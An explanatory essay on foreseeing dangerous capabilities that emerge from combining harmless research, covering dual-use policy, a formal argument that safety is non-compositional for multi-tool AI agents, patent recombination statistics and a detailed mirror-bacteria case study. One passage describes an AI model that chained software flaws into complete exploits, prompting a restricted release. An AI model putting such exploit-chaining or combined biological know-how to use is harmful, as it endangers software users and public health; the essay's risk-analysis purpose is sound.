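# Can dangerous capabilities be foreseen when they arise from combining harmless lines of research?

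## How can harmless research add up to a dangerous capability?

A dangerous combination is a set of techniques, tools, materials or findings that together allow severe harm, although none of them does so alone. Economists and historians of technology have long described invention as the joining of existing things. Their work has had little contact with that of specialists in biosecurity and arms control, who study how people could turn well-meant research to harmful ends. The rules that have come out of the specialists' work mostly apply to one project at a time. Foreseeing a dangerous combination depends on how predictable new combinations are and on whether anyone is looking for the dangerous ones.

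People who closely study one line of research can still overlook what it could produce when combined with others. In *Building Decision Points Into Research's Slipperiest Slopes* (2025), Evans, Callender and colleagues recall that they met for several years to discuss the ethics of mirror-image biomolecules, but had not specifically considered mirror bacteria, hypothetical cells made of such molecules, before a larger group of scientists took up the question.

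### Components and dual-use research

A component is any technique, tool, material or finding that people can combine with others. A research line is a series of projects that develops one component or a few closely related ones. Recombination means making something new by joining existing components. Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues (2014) give the laser as an example in *Invention as a Combinatorial Process*. Building one takes highly reflective optical cavities, a sufficiently pure medium for amplifying light, and a supply of light at specific wavelengths. Youn and colleagues distinguish a new technology, which adds to the stock of building blocks, from a new invention, which combines blocks, old or new, in a way nobody has seen before.

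Policy writers often use the term "convergence" for the growing joint use of technologies that once developed separately. *Bio Plus X* (Brockmann, Bauer and Boulanin, 2019), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, finds no agreed definition and treats convergence as a spectrum, on which technologies may move closer without ever merging. Convergence is a trend between whole fields, and it can continue for decades without producing a dangerous combination. Such a combination can also come from fields that otherwise have little to do with each other.

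Dual-use research is done for a good purpose, but someone could also use its results to do harm. The World Health Organization (WHO) defines it in much these terms in its *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* (2022), and adds a narrower category, dual-use research of concern, for work that someone could easily misapply with little or no modification. The United States used a similar test in its 2012 policy, since replaced. ASPR's *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework*, a page from the US health department's preparedness office, summarises the test as whether someone could "directly" misapply the results to pose a significant threat.

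Both tests measure how directly one project's results could lead to harm. A component that is harmless until it is combined with two others, all from laboratories unaware of each other, would score as far from misuse, so a reviewer who applied the definition correctly would let it through.

### What patents and citations record

Studying recombination in bulk requires a record of which components people have combined, and patents provide the longest one. A patent gives its holder the right to exclude others from making, using or selling an invention for a limited time. In the United States, the invention must be new, useful and not obvious, and the applicant must define exactly what the patent covers in numbered claims. A patent should also cover a single invention. Youn and colleagues point out that nobody can patent a jet engine as a whole, though inventors can patent its many parts individually.

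Patent examiners label each patent with codes for the technologies that make the invention new. The US system had 474 broad classes and about 161,000 codes when Youn and colleagues wrote. Code 505/160, for example, stands for the use of superconductors above 30 kelvin to measure or test physical properties. Two or more codes on the same patent are evidence that the invention combines technologies, and 77% of the US patents granted from 1790 to 2010 have at least two.

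Another trace comes from citations, which are references in a later document to an earlier one. Scientists cite the papers they build on, while patent applicants and examiners cite earlier work as a basis for judging what is new. When a later document cites two earlier ones, analysts call this co-citation and take it as a hint that someone sees the two as related.

Patent records have limitations that matter when searching for dangers. A patent's codes cover only the technologies relevant to its novelty, so they may omit an ordinary but essential one. Inventors patent what they hope to own, so the records leave out much basic science. When the US patent office introduces a new code, it also applies the code to older patents that fit, so a patent may carry a label that didn't exist when the inventor filed it.

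### Why safe parts do not make a safe whole

Someone who has components A and B can do everything that either one allows alone, and may also be able to do things that neither allows alone. So if the pair allows nothing dangerous, neither component does, but components that are each safe alone may still be dangerous together.

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, formalizes this for AI systems made up of many tools, but the argument is general. The model has a list of capabilities and a list of rules. Each rule specifies a capability that anyone with a certain set of capabilities also gains. The closure of a set S of capabilities, written cl(S), is the set reached by starting with S and repeatedly adding whatever the rules give until nothing new appears. Some capabilities are forbidden, and S is safe if cl(S) contains none of them.

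Adding capabilities to a set never shrinks its closure, so if S is a subset of T, then cl(S) is a subset of cl(T). Every subset of a safe set is therefore safe. Spera uses three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f, to show that the union of two safe sets can be unsafe. Here f is forbidden, and the only rule is that u₁ and u₂ together give f. The sets {u₁} and {u₂} are safe because each is its own closure, but cl({u₁, u₂}) is {u₁, u₂, f}, so their union is unsafe.

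The failure can occur only because some rules require several conditions together. If every rule had a single condition, anything two sets could reach jointly, one of them could already reach alone, and checking each set separately would catch every danger. A system that reviews projects one by one therefore rests on the unstated assumption that each danger has a single sufficient cause. Spera also defines a minimal unsafe set as an unsafe set that becomes safe if any one member is removed. A dangerous combination is a minimal unsafe set with at least two members. If it has three, every pair within it is safe, so a reviewer who checked every pair would still miss the danger.

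Spera examined records of AI agents completing tasks with several software tools and found such joint conditions in 42.6% of the cases. The figure describes software, so applying it to laboratories would be a stretch. Spera doesn't present the underlying idea as new, since security engineers have known for decades that an intruder can combine several minor permissions into a major one. In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) likewise use the theory of computation to conclude that AI agents that are provably safe alone can behave unsafely as a group.

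The proof assumes that people never lose a capability once they gain it, which is one of two conditions that limit its use in overseeing research. The assumption is reasonable for knowledge, which nobody can take back, but harm can fall even as capabilities grow. If A makes a disease possible and B is a vaccine against it, the world with both is less dangerous than the world with A alone, even though nobody has lost any ability. The proof covers only what people could do, so a judgement of risk also has to consider defences.

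The other condition, that Spera's procedure starts from a complete list of rules, is more serious. In research, the rule that combining A and B produces a dangerous capability is the one nobody has written down. The mathematics shows that approving each part cannot establish that the whole is safe, but it doesn't make the missing rule any easier to find.

The US government already recognizes that harmless pieces of information can become sensitive when combined. Under *Compilation* (2013), a section of the US Code of Federal Regulations, officials may classify a collection of individually unclassified items if together they reveal an additional association or relationship that meets the standard for secrecy and that the items do not reveal singly. The rule's authority comes from the White House's *Classified National Security Information* (2009), the executive order on classifying and declassifying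 government secrets. An earlier order contained the same provision, and the Federation of American Scientists has reported that the US Navy's chief told his classifiers to pay it more attention. But a classifier can see the whole compilation, whereas when lines of research are spread over several institutions, there may be no one who can see all the pieces.

### What the numbers do to project-by-project review

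Most oversight of risky research happens one project at a time. In July, the United States Government (2026) issued a policy to stop high-risk life sciences research. A lead scientist who applies for federal money must first decide whether the proposed work meets a set definition of dangerous research and attest to the answer in writing. The institution certifies the application, and the funding agency evaluates each proposal it is considering.

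An institution that reviews each of its 200 projects separately makes 200 reviews, but checking combinations of projects takes far more. Among n projects there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples, so 200 projects form 19,900 pairs and 1,313,400 triples. If each comparison took an hour, one reviewer working 2,000 hours a year would need about ten years for the pairs and more than 650 years for the triples. Doubling the number of projects to 400 roughly quadruples the pairs, to 79,800, and increases the triples about eightfold, to nearly 10.6 million.

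Harmless projects can also combine across institutions. If two institutions have 200 projects each, there are 40,000 ways to pair a project from one with a project from the other, and neither review committee would ordinarily see both projects in any pair. The scientists themselves may miss these combinations too. WHO acknowledges in its *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026) that many researchers may not fully recognise when their own work has dual-use potential. Recognising a dangerous combination is harder, because they would also have to know what people in another field are doing.

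Not all of the 19,900 pairs are risks, and an expert could dismiss most of them at a glance. Youn and colleagues apply the same counting formula to patent codes and find that inventors have made only a small subset of the possible combinations. Many of the rest would be useless, like their example of an espresso-making toothbrush. But someone still has to check every pair, and one that deserves closer study may look as odd as the toothbrush.

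Reviewers can avoid much of the counting by working backwards from a capability they fear. They list the components it requires and watch only those. The 2026 US policy expressly includes one such capability, the creation of mirror organisms, in a footnote to its definition of dangerous research. But working backwards is possible only after someone has thought of the capability, so reviewers still need foresight at an earlier stage.

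### Three situations that look alike

People use the phrase "unforeseen capability" for at least three different situations, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

Sometimes several groups pursuing useful ends together make a harmful capability possible without any of them intending it. Research on mirror-image molecules is an example. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, judges that the molecules themselves pose minimal risk because they are inert and cannot replicate, but the technology for making them could eventually help someone assemble a whole mirror cell. An investigator would find no guilty party in such a case, and honest scientists would probably stop if someone showed them where the work was heading.

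In other cases, researchers publish their work in good faith, and someone who wants to cause harm combines the results. Evans and colleagues proposed agreed points at which mirror-life researchers would pause and reassess. A respondent in *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, in Issues in Science and Technology, called this an excellent procedure for legitimate researchers but objected that it takes too little account of people who would seek catastrophe deliberately. The objection is fair, because a pause binds only those who agree to it. The useful time to act against anyone else is before the last missing component is public. An accident of the first type can also lead to deliberate misuse, because once a capability is within reach, someone may use it even if nobody originally wanted it.

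A single project can also surprise its developers. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model from Anthropic, could turn software flaws into building blocks for an attack and combine them into a complete one. Anthropic had not specifically trained the model to do this; the skill came with general progress in coding and reasoning. This resembles recombination, but one company owned the whole system, so an ordinary review had something to examine. Anthropic could test the model before release, and it restricted the release because of what its testers saw. Dangerous combinations are harder to review because the capability belongs to no single project. They therefore include only cases in which nobody intended the result or only the last person did.

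### What foresight would have to deliver

A useful warning has to name the components that would combine into a dangerous capability, including the ones still missing. "Biology and artificial intelligence are converging" is true but too vague to act on. Specific warnings are needed because almost any result can count as a step towards something bad. Evans and colleagues take this reasoning to what they call an absurdist endpoint: "All biochemistry produces precursor knowledge." But a warning precise enough to guide a funder may also guide an attacker, which makes it an information hazard, a risk of harm from spreading true information.

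Foreseeing a dangerous capability also requires estimating how soon it could arrive. Spera offers a partial measure, the smallest number of further capabilities that someone would need to acquire before a given goal comes within reach. Other things being equal, a goal at distance one deserves more attention than a goal at distance five. But other things are often not equal, since one missing component may take a summer and another forty years, and the measure counts each as one step.

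A forecaster also has to judge how dangerous the result would be compared with the alternatives. The components have uses of their own, so stopping a line of research harms people too, even if they are hard to identify. Someone who can tell that two technologies are about to be combined may still not know whether the combination matters. Patent codes may help predict combinations, but they describe what an invention does and include no estimate of what a malicious person might do with it.

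Finally, the warning must come while someone can still act on it. The independent board that reviews potentially dangerous proposals under the 2026 US policy aims to make a recommendation within 90 days, and that is for a single proposal already submitted. Agreement among several funders or governments would take far longer. The warning has to come before the last component is published or on sale, but after there is enough evidence to persuade people who would rather carry on. That interval may be years for some combinations and may not exist for others.

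## How often are inventions new combinations of existing parts?

Youn and colleagues estimate that about six in ten US patents from 1790 to 2010 carried a set of technology codes that no earlier patent had carried. This suggests that new combinations are a normal result of invention, which makes them less useful as a warning sign. How much less useful depends on what the researchers counted as new.

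### Counting patents, codes and combinations

Youn and colleagues explain their count with five imaginary patents. In the first year, the patent office grants patent 1, with the single code A, and patent 2, with A and B. In the second year it grants patent 3, with A and B again, patent 4, with C, D and E, and patent 5, with E alone. The running totals are:

| | Patents | Distinct codes | Distinct combinations |
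|---|---|---|---|
| End of year 1 | 2 | 2 (A, B) | 2 (A; AB) |
| End of year 2 | 5 | 5 (A, B, C, D, E) | 4 (A; AB; CDE; E) |

Patent 3 adds only to the number of patents, because patent 2 already had the same set of codes. Patent 4 adds three new codes but only one new combination. Patent 5 adds a new combination because no earlier patent had code E by itself.

Some of these "combinations" therefore consist of a single code, but this has little effect on the long-run figure. Kim, Cerigo and colleagues (2015), in *Technological novelty profile and invention's future impact*, count 8.9 million US utility patents, which cover inventions rather than designs or plants, up to the end of 2014. At 0.6 new combinations per patent, they would contain about 5.3 million distinct combinations. Only about 161,000 codes exist, so single codes could make up at most about 3% of that total.

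The count also treats two combinations as the same only if all their codes match. If hundreds of patents have codes A and B, the first with A, B and C is a new combination. A patent can therefore count as new by adding one detail to something very familiar.

In the real record, the numbers of patents, technology codes and combinations of codes all grew exponentially for the first 80 years. Almost every early patent introduced a technology new to the patent office, partly because inventors were rushing to patent things that already existed. New codes became rare after about 1870. By the late nineteenth century, about 150,000 codes already existed, if each is dated by the oldest patent that fits it rather than by when the office introduced the label.

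Invention has come to depend less on new parts and more on combining existing ones. Youn and colleagues find that the number of combinations, C, has kept rising in a straight line with the number of patents, P, so that C ≈ 0.6P. A coefficient of 1 would mean that every patent brought a new combination, and one close to 0 would mean that inventors did little except refine existing combinations. The share of patents with a single code fell from nearly half in the nineteenth century to about 12% when the study appeared.

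### The rate has changed over time

In *Inventing Modern Invention*, Hartog, Gomez-Lievano and colleagues (2024) digitized patent yearbooks covering about 1.6 million patents and used other databases to extend the series to 2000. They found that the share of patents with a new combination fell in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, then rose rapidly between 1920 and 1950. The rise occurred in all six of the broad technological sectors they examined and was more pronounced in newer fields such as chemistry, electronics and communications. These findings make it hard to accept the earlier claim by Youn and colleagues that the ratio of new combinations to patents was "arguably invariant" over almost 200 years.

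The two results conflict less than they seem to. A line fitted to a running total averages out differences between decades, whereas Hartog and colleagues calculated the share separately for successive groups of patents. They also left out patents with inventors living abroad. The 0.6 figure is best read as a long-run average that may be far from the share in any particular decade.

Whether new combinations became more or less common after 1950 depends on how finely one divides technology. Hartog and colleagues looked at both broad technology classes and the detailed codes within them. New combinations of classes, which on average mark a larger departure from earlier work, became less common from the 1950s, while new combinations of detailed codes kept becoming more common until at least the 1980s.

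Hartog and colleagues connect the take-off in the 1920s to the spread of industrial research laboratories, in which companies employed permanent teams of specialists. Patents from these laboratories were more likely than others to contain new combinations of classes, especially when a team had filed them. The researchers take no strong position on why the laboratories spread, and the timing alone can't prove that they drove the whole increase. But new codes had been rare for half a century by then, so a sudden supply of new parts is an unlikely explanation. A change in how research is organized can lead people to combine existing components much faster, and a forecaster who tracked only the components would miss the acceleration.

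### Inventors use few of the possible combinations

The 161,000 codes could form about 13 billion pairs and nearly 700 trillion triples. Patents carry three or four codes on average, according to Kim and colleagues. Even if all the estimated 5.3 million combinations were triples, inventors would have used fewer than one in a hundred million of the triples available. The gap between used and possible combinations has widened over time, because each extra code per patent multiplies the number of possibilities.

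Inventors reuse combinations far more often than they would if they chose at random. Youn and colleagues estimate that with 10,000 codes, random choice would produce the same combination twice with a probability of about one in 10,000, but about 40% of patents reuse an existing combination. Random choice would also spread the reuse fairly evenly, whereas some combinations recur very often and most hardly at all. Among the heavily used ones, the share used more than x times falls roughly as x to the power −2.4, so doubling x cuts the share to about a fifth.

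Uselessness is probably only part of the reason so few combinations ever appear. Youn and colleagues also suggest that professions, markets and established skills keep inventors on certain paths, and that earlier choices limit later ones. Properties of the technologies themselves may rule out some combinations, but the patent data don't separate these explanations. The difference matters for safety, since a combination that physics rules out will stay unused, but one that is missing only because two professions rarely meet could appear as soon as someone trains in both.

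Inventors also keep using old components. Youn and colleagues find no systematic relation between a code's age and how often inventors use it. Patents applied for since 2000 include 89% of all codes, and 99% of codes have never gone more than seven years without use. A list of components to watch therefore could not safely drop a technique merely because it is old.

### Narrow and broad combinations

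An invention may combine neighbouring techniques or very different ones. Youn and colleagues call a patent's combination of technology codes narrow if all the codes belong to one technology class and broad if they come from more than one. A broad combination may still be familiar if many earlier patents joined the same classes, and a patent can make a new narrow combination by adding one more code from the same class to a well-known set.

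Over the whole record, about 44% of patents with several codes are narrow. The share was about half before 1930, fell to about 30% in the decades after the Second World War, and began rising around 1970, eventually returning to about half. Youn and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the return to narrow combinations, but don't test either: truly novel combinations may be hard to keep producing, or incentives may have shifted towards specialization. The rise coincided with a surge in patenting. More than half of all US patents date from after 1980, so even a constant share would have meant many more broad combinations.

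An invention's breadth is a poor guide to its importance. The patent on recombinant DNA, the technique for joining genetic material from different sources, has 24 codes, 20 of them from a single class. The other four make it just barely broad by the strict definition. Few inventions have done more to change what biologists can make, but a search for unlikely combinations of distant fields could easily have missed it.

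*The double-edged sword of recombination* describes a disagreement among scholars of innovation about which kind of search produces breakthroughs. Some argue that people who stay within a narrow domain become locked into its way of thinking, so breakthroughs require distant or diverse knowledge. Others argue that only someone searching closely within a domain finds the openings that lead to a breakthrough. If the second view is even partly right, reviewers who look for danger only where disciplines meet are overlooking much of the research that could produce it.

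### Measuring how unusual a combination is

Calling each combination new or old loses a lot of information, so some researchers measure how far a pairing departs from chance. The usual measure is a z-score, z = (o − μ)/σ, where o is the number of times two codes appear together on a patent, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that number if codes were assigned to patents at random. A positive score means the pairing is conventional, and a negative score means it is rarer than chance.

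Kim and colleagues give an example with 41 patents. Code A appears on 20 of them and code B on 16, but only the newest patent has both. By chance, the two codes would be expected to appear together on 20 × 16/41, or about 7.8 patents, with a standard deviation of about 1.6. The actual number, one, is about 4.3 standard deviations lower, so the pairing has a score of −4.3, which is very unusual. If the newest patent instead joined A to D, a code used only once before, the expected number would be 20 × 2/41, or about one. The actual number would also be one, so the score would be close to zero.

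Both patents contain a pairing nobody had made before, but only the first stands out. The z-score is good for finding pairs of popular technologies that people have rarely combined, but it rarely detects the first use of a rare component. This is a serious weakness for early warning, because the last part needed for a dangerous combination may well be a component that has only just appeared.

Finer labels make the problem worse. Most of the detailed codes are so rare that two of them appearing together even once is more than chance would predict, and Kim and colleagues found that almost every pairing then looks conventional. They had to group the codes into broader categories to find unusual pairings, so it is hard to keep the detail and still measure how surprising a combination is.

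Kim and colleagues applied the method to patents from 1836 to 2014 and found that new combinations consist mostly of conventional pairings. Many have a standard core with one unusual addition, so invention appears more conservative than it would from the six-in-ten figure alone. Over time, the typical pairing within a new combination became more conventional, while the most unusual pairing became more unusual by comparison.

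### Do unusual combinations matter more?

Fleming (2001), in *Recombinant uncertainty in technological search*, argued that technological change is uncertain because inventors work with unfamiliar components and combinations. Such experiments lead to less useful inventions on average, but their results vary more. Ke, Pan and Mao (2025), reviewing this literature in *The geography of novel and atypical research*, explain that he measured an invention's usefulness by how often later patents cited it.

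Unfamiliar combinations can succeed less on average and still produce more extreme successes, if their results vary more. In an invented example, familiar combinations average 10 citations with a standard deviation of 2, and unfamiliar ones average 8 with a standard deviation of 6. If both followed a bell curve, about one familiar combination in 3.5 million would receive more than 20 citations, compared with one unfamiliar combination in 44. Real citation counts don't follow a bell curve, but the same reasoning applies to harm. The fact that most unfamiliar combinations lead nowhere is little reassurance if the concern is the rare one that has extreme effects.

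Scientific papers show a related pattern. In *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, Uzzi and three co-authors (2013) analyzed 17.9 million papers, treating the journals in each paper's reference list as its components. They shuffled the citations by computer, preserving how many each paper gave and received, and compared how often each pair of journals appeared together in the real and shuffled citations. In 1980, for example, the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* appeared with *Experientia* more often than in the shuffled citations (a score of 21.55) and with *Life Sciences* less often (−17.67).

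Most papers drew on conventional pairings of journals. In the 1990s, the median pairing was rarer than chance in only 2.67% of papers. About 41% met a looser test, which required only the most unusual tenth of a paper's pairings to be rarer than chance. Even among journal pairs from different disciplines, only 40.1% were rarer than chance.

Uzzi and his co-authors then divided the papers into four groups and calculated how many in each were among the 5% most cited after eight years:

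| Paper's typical pairing | Paper's most unusual pairings | Highly cited papers per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| More conventional than in most papers | Rarer than chance | 9.11 |
| More conventional than in most papers | Not rarer than chance | 5.82 |
| Less conventional than in most papers | Rarer than chance | 5.33 |
| Less conventional than in most papers | Not rarer than chance | 2.05 |

The most successful papers built on very familiar knowledge and added something unusual. Teams of three or more included rare pairings 49.7% of the time, compared with 36.1% for single authors.

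The finding has held up reasonably well. Ke and colleagues repeated the analysis on nearly 38 million papers from a different database. The same group had the highest rate, although for the 1990s it was 7.85 per 100 instead of 9.11. The group's advantage also seems to be shrinking, with its rate falling from 9.08 in the 1960s to 7.37 in the 2000s. Kim and colleagues found that patents with a conventional core and a novel addition did best, with almost 9% becoming highly cited, and that wholly novel patents did worst. The 9% is somewhat inflated, because they chose the dividing lines between groups to make it as high as possible.

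The pattern is a weak way to pick out individual papers. The top group in Uzzi's data contained only 6.7% of papers. Only 9.11 of every 100 papers in that group were highly cited, so more than 90% were not, and the group supplied only about one in eight of all highly cited papers. Citations are also a poor measure of harm. They show what other scientists found useful enough to mention, and a person planning misuse could rely on a paper that hardly anyone cites.

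Citations also arrive late. Ke and colleagues stress that a paper's novelty is fixed at publication, while its impact depends on how others receive it. They cite earlier research in which highly novel papers appeared in less prominent journals and took longer to gain recognition. A monitor that waited for citations to confirm that an unusual combination was important would tend to be slowest to recognize the most unusual ones.

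### Combination since 1984

Patents continued to combine more technologies well into this century. *Uncovering multi-technology convergence patterns with hypergraphs* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 2.4 million US patents filed from 1984 to 2018. The average number of technologies per patent rose from 1.47 to 2.06, and after 2013 more than half of the patents involved at least two.

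That share is lower than the 77% that Youn and colleagues found for the longer period, but the two figures are not comparable because the studies use different labels. Huang and colleagues sort technology into 634 subclasses of a newer classification system, so two detailed techniques from the same subclass count as one technology. Both studies find an upward trend.

Combinations across the system's main sections rose sharply after 2006, but two pairings, physics with electricity and physics with industrial operations, account for about 59% of the increase. Physics, which includes computing in this system, rose from 21.55% to 30.66% of the technologies in new combinations, while chemistry fell from 20.62% to 8.29%. The general rise in recombination therefore comes mostly from computing and electronics. It gives little reason to think that biological techniques, for example, are combining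 faster than before.

Huang and colleagues also apply a much stricter test of what counts as a combination. The technologies must appear together more often than chance would predict, and on more patents than at least 90% of other combinations do. By that test, only 1,978 combinations in the patents of 2014 to 2018 were new compared with the previous five years, few enough for people to read through. But a combination passes only after several inventors have used it, so the test misses combinations when they first appear.

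### Why novelty cannot serve as an alarm

The looser count allows a rough estimate of how many warnings a system would issue if it flagged every new combination. If more than half of 8.9 million patents date from after 1980, inventors have obtained over 120,000 a year since then. At six new combinations for every ten patents, the system would have issued about 200 warnings a day for US patents alone. Nearly all of them would have been for ordinary improvements such as better hinges and cheaper circuits.

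A new combination of technology classes is some evidence that a patent will be influential. Hartog and colleagues compared their measure with an independent list of breakthrough patents, chosen because their text differed from earlier patents and resembled later ones. The breakthroughs were 84% more likely to have a new combination of classes. But a breakthrough in this sense is a patent that others followed, which could be for a safer battery or a new poison. Youn and colleagues say their research doesn't address the quality of inventions, and technology codes don't record whether an invention is dangerous.

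A warning system that flags new combinations would also miss dangers. Patent codes cover only what is new about an invention, so a combination that relies on an ordinary technique may not be recorded as a combination. Trade secrets and classified work don't appear in patents or journal citations. A dangerous use may also come from a combination that inventors patented long ago for something harmless, which a search for new combinations would not find.

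## Which dangerous capabilities have come from combined research?

Patent counts measure how often people combine technologies, but we need to look at particular cases to learn who notices that a combination is dangerous, and how early. The best-documented case is mirror life, which nobody has made yet. Drug-discovery software, stealth aircraft and a recent record in factoring large numbers are useful comparisons because in each case someone combined parts first developed for other purposes.

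### The two research lines behind mirror life

Many biological molecules are chiral, which means they can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Living things build their DNA and RNA from right-handed units and their proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would be a cell with every such molecule reversed, and a laboratory might be able to make one. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) explain in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that evolution could not produce one, because it works in small steps and would have to reverse all the molecules at once.

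Chemists have good reasons to make mirror molecules. The body breaks them down slowly, so a mirror protein could last longer as a drug, and it may also provoke fewer immune reactions. Researchers also use mirror proteins to work out the structures of natural ones (Ireland 2026, *Danger in the mirror*). Mirror versions of the enzymes that copy and read genes have made the molecules much easier to make. By 2024, chemists could make large working mirror proteins and strands of mirror DNA about a thousand units long.

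A separate community of biologists is trying to build ordinary cells from non-living parts. Their goals, which don't require mirror molecules, are to understand how cells work and eventually to have synthetic cells produce drugs, fuels and other chemicals.

Research on mirror molecules and research on synthetic cells become dangerous together because a cell with all its molecules reversed should work like the original. Once someone can assemble an ordinary bacterium from synthetic parts, the same method should assemble a mirror bacterium from mirror parts. In BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026), Sebastian Oehm, one of Adamala's co-authors, described the mirror molecules as the ingredients and the synthetic-cell method as the recipe, and said, "We don't have either yet." Adamala and colleagues also think it plausible that someone could convert a natural bacterium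 into a mirror one step by step, so holding back the synthetic-cell method might not be enough to prevent mirror bacteria.

### Thirty years of passing warnings

The idea that a mirror organism could be dangerous predates both research lines in their present form. In 1992, after a team reported the first mirror-image protein, chemists at Purdue University wrote in *Science* that mirror organisms "would have built-in immunity to attack from normal life". They urged anyone planning to synthesise life to consider this before starting.

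Hardly anyone pursued this further. For a 2010 article, WIRED asked George Church, a geneticist who later signed the 2024 warning, about mirror pathogens. He at first replied that they could not infect humans, according to *Biological risk from the mirror world*, an essay published alongside the warning.

Funders began to support mirror life as a goal. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) describes a four-day workshop in February 2019 where about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists chose ambitious ideas for the US National Science Foundation. Mirror bacteria became a leading candidate. John Glass, a pioneer of synthetic cells who attended, recalls that everybody thought the idea was cool. The foundation then awarded $4 million to a group that planned to "design, construct and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells". Chinese, German and European Union funders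 backed related work.

Mirror life is an awkward example of an unforeseen combination, because scientists had foreseen the combination, wanted it and proposed it in a grant application, but had overlooked the danger. Recognizing the danger required knowledge that neither the chemists nor the cell builders had. Glass told Ornes that the 2019 meeting included no immunologist and no specialist in infectious disease.

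Chemists and cell builders had also misjudged how close the capability was. The chemists did not know how much progress the cell builders had made, and the cell builders did not realize how large the chemists' mirror molecules had become. Specialists who know only one half of a combination tend to assume that the other half is a long way off.

### How researchers came to see the combined risk

The first serious investigation of the danger began outside the field. Around 2016, staff at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, began compiling files on catastrophic biological risks, and one staff member suggested looking into mirror life. In 2019 the organisation began to fund biosecurity research by Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who was already known for warning about the misuse of gene drives, a technology he had helped to develop.

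Esvelt grew more worried as he read about microbial growth, predators and immunology. In February 2022 he put his concerns to David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, hoping that Relman would find a mistake. Relman could not, and he went on to ask ecologists, immunologists and other microbiologists. "Something about it was new to every person," he told Ornes.

From late 2023, a larger group turned these conversations into a formal test by asking experts to disprove the hypothesis that mirror cells would pose an existential threat. The immunologist Timothy Hand was not worried at first, because mammals can make antibodies against almost any shape. He then realized that the immune response could fail earlier. The cells that detect invaders use chiral receptors, and if they miss a mirror bacterium, the body may never start making antibodies. Hand's first answer was reasonable, and it would have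 reassured a reviewer who had asked only for a quick opinion.

Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist who had shared the 2019 grant, told Ornes she was embarrassed that she had not raised the risks herself. Glass said he began to feel ill as he realised where two decades of his work might lead.

The process from Esvelt's funding to publication took about five years and relied heavily on personal contacts. No monitoring system triggered it. The clearest sign of danger was the grant's public description, which stated the aim in plain English, but only a reader who understood immunity, or asked someone who did, would have found it alarming.

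### The warning of December 2024

Adamala and 37 co-authors published their warning about mirror bacteria in *Science* alongside a 299-page technical report. Most of them had initially doubted that the bacteria could pose a major risk. Their argument has several steps, each open to challenge.

To survive, mirror bacteria would first need nutrients they could use. Many natural nutrients are chiral, meaning they have a handedness, and might be useless to them. But some common bacteria grow well on nutrients without handedness, which are plentiful enough in the environment and inside animals. Mirror bacteria would also have to escape the immune system. Ordinary bacteria regularly enter the body through small breaks in the skin and gut, and the body normally clears them. If it could not clear mirror bacteria, they might multiply until they killed their host, and this could happen in many species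 of animals and plants.

Outside the body, the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and many other predators might be unable to digest them. Mirror bacteria could then spread like an invasive species. Adamala and colleagues expect countermeasures such as mirror antibiotics to protect only some people and crops, since nobody could treat whole ecosystems. They also do not trust built-in safeguards, which could fail through evolution or human error, or because someone removed them.

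The group found little benefit in creating mirror bacteria, since chemists can make useful mirror molecules without them. It therefore recommended a ban on research that aims to create mirror organisms, and controls on a few of the components closest to one. It explicitly supported continued research on mirror drugs and most work on synthetic cells. This separation between useful and dangerous research is unusually clear for a dual-use problem.

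They judged that the capability was probably at least a decade away and would take large investments and major technical advances. *The story of mirror life* (2025) gives a range of 10 to 50 years, depending on how many steps turn out to be hard, and quotes Jack Szostak, a chemist and Nobel laureate who signed the warning, as saying it is "probably quite some ways off". Church has said that a sufficiently mischievous person could already start from published work, according to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*. These views are compatible, since someone could start long before they could finish, but an official would infer very different degrees of urgency from them.

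### Where mirror life stands in 2026

Synthetic-cell research has moved quickly since the warning. In July, Adamala and Aaron Engelhart announced SpudCell, which the University of Minnesota's *World's first synthetic cell with a complete life cycle* (2026) describes as built entirely from non-living components. It copies its DNA, grows and divides, but needs constant help. Science News' *No, SpudCells aren't alive* reports that researchers must feed it bubbles of protein-building machinery and use chemicals to make it grow and divide. Quanta Magazine explains that those bubbles contain ribosomes, which assemble proteins.

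Ribosomes are also the main missing component in mirror-life research. Each consists of more than 50 proteins folded together with RNA, and Oehm told BBC Science Focus that nobody can make a synthetic one, in either mirror or natural form, that is efficient enough to support a cell. Progress on ribosomes would advance both lines of research, which is why some researchers want mirror work to stop short of making them.

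More such progress is likely. *Asian Roadmap for Building a Synthetic Cell* (2026), from the Shenzhen Institutes of Advanced Technology (SIAT), reports that over 100 scientists from six Asian countries published a ten-year plan for building synthetic cells in May. SIAT's president, Chenli Liu, signed the 2024 warning. Liu's and Adamala's work is consistent with that warning, which encouraged most research on synthetic cells. But as this research advances, preventing mirror life depends more on controlling research into mirror-image molecules.

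In November, *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, from the research organisation RAND (Glickstein et al., 2026), still put the capability 10 to 30 years away, the same range that experts gave at the end of 2024. The range did not change despite two years and one notable advance, so it is probably too coarse to show how much time is left.

The warning changed what scientists were trying to do. Two of its authors wrote in Think Global Health that, to their knowledge, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. In February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless later research showed convincingly that the risks were not severe. A UNESCO committee recommended a global moratorium, although Ireland found no sign of one a year later. In March 2026, the UN Scientific Advisory Board called for international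 safeguards well before the capability exists. The Carnegie Endowment's Mirror Life Policy Working Group is drafting recommendations.

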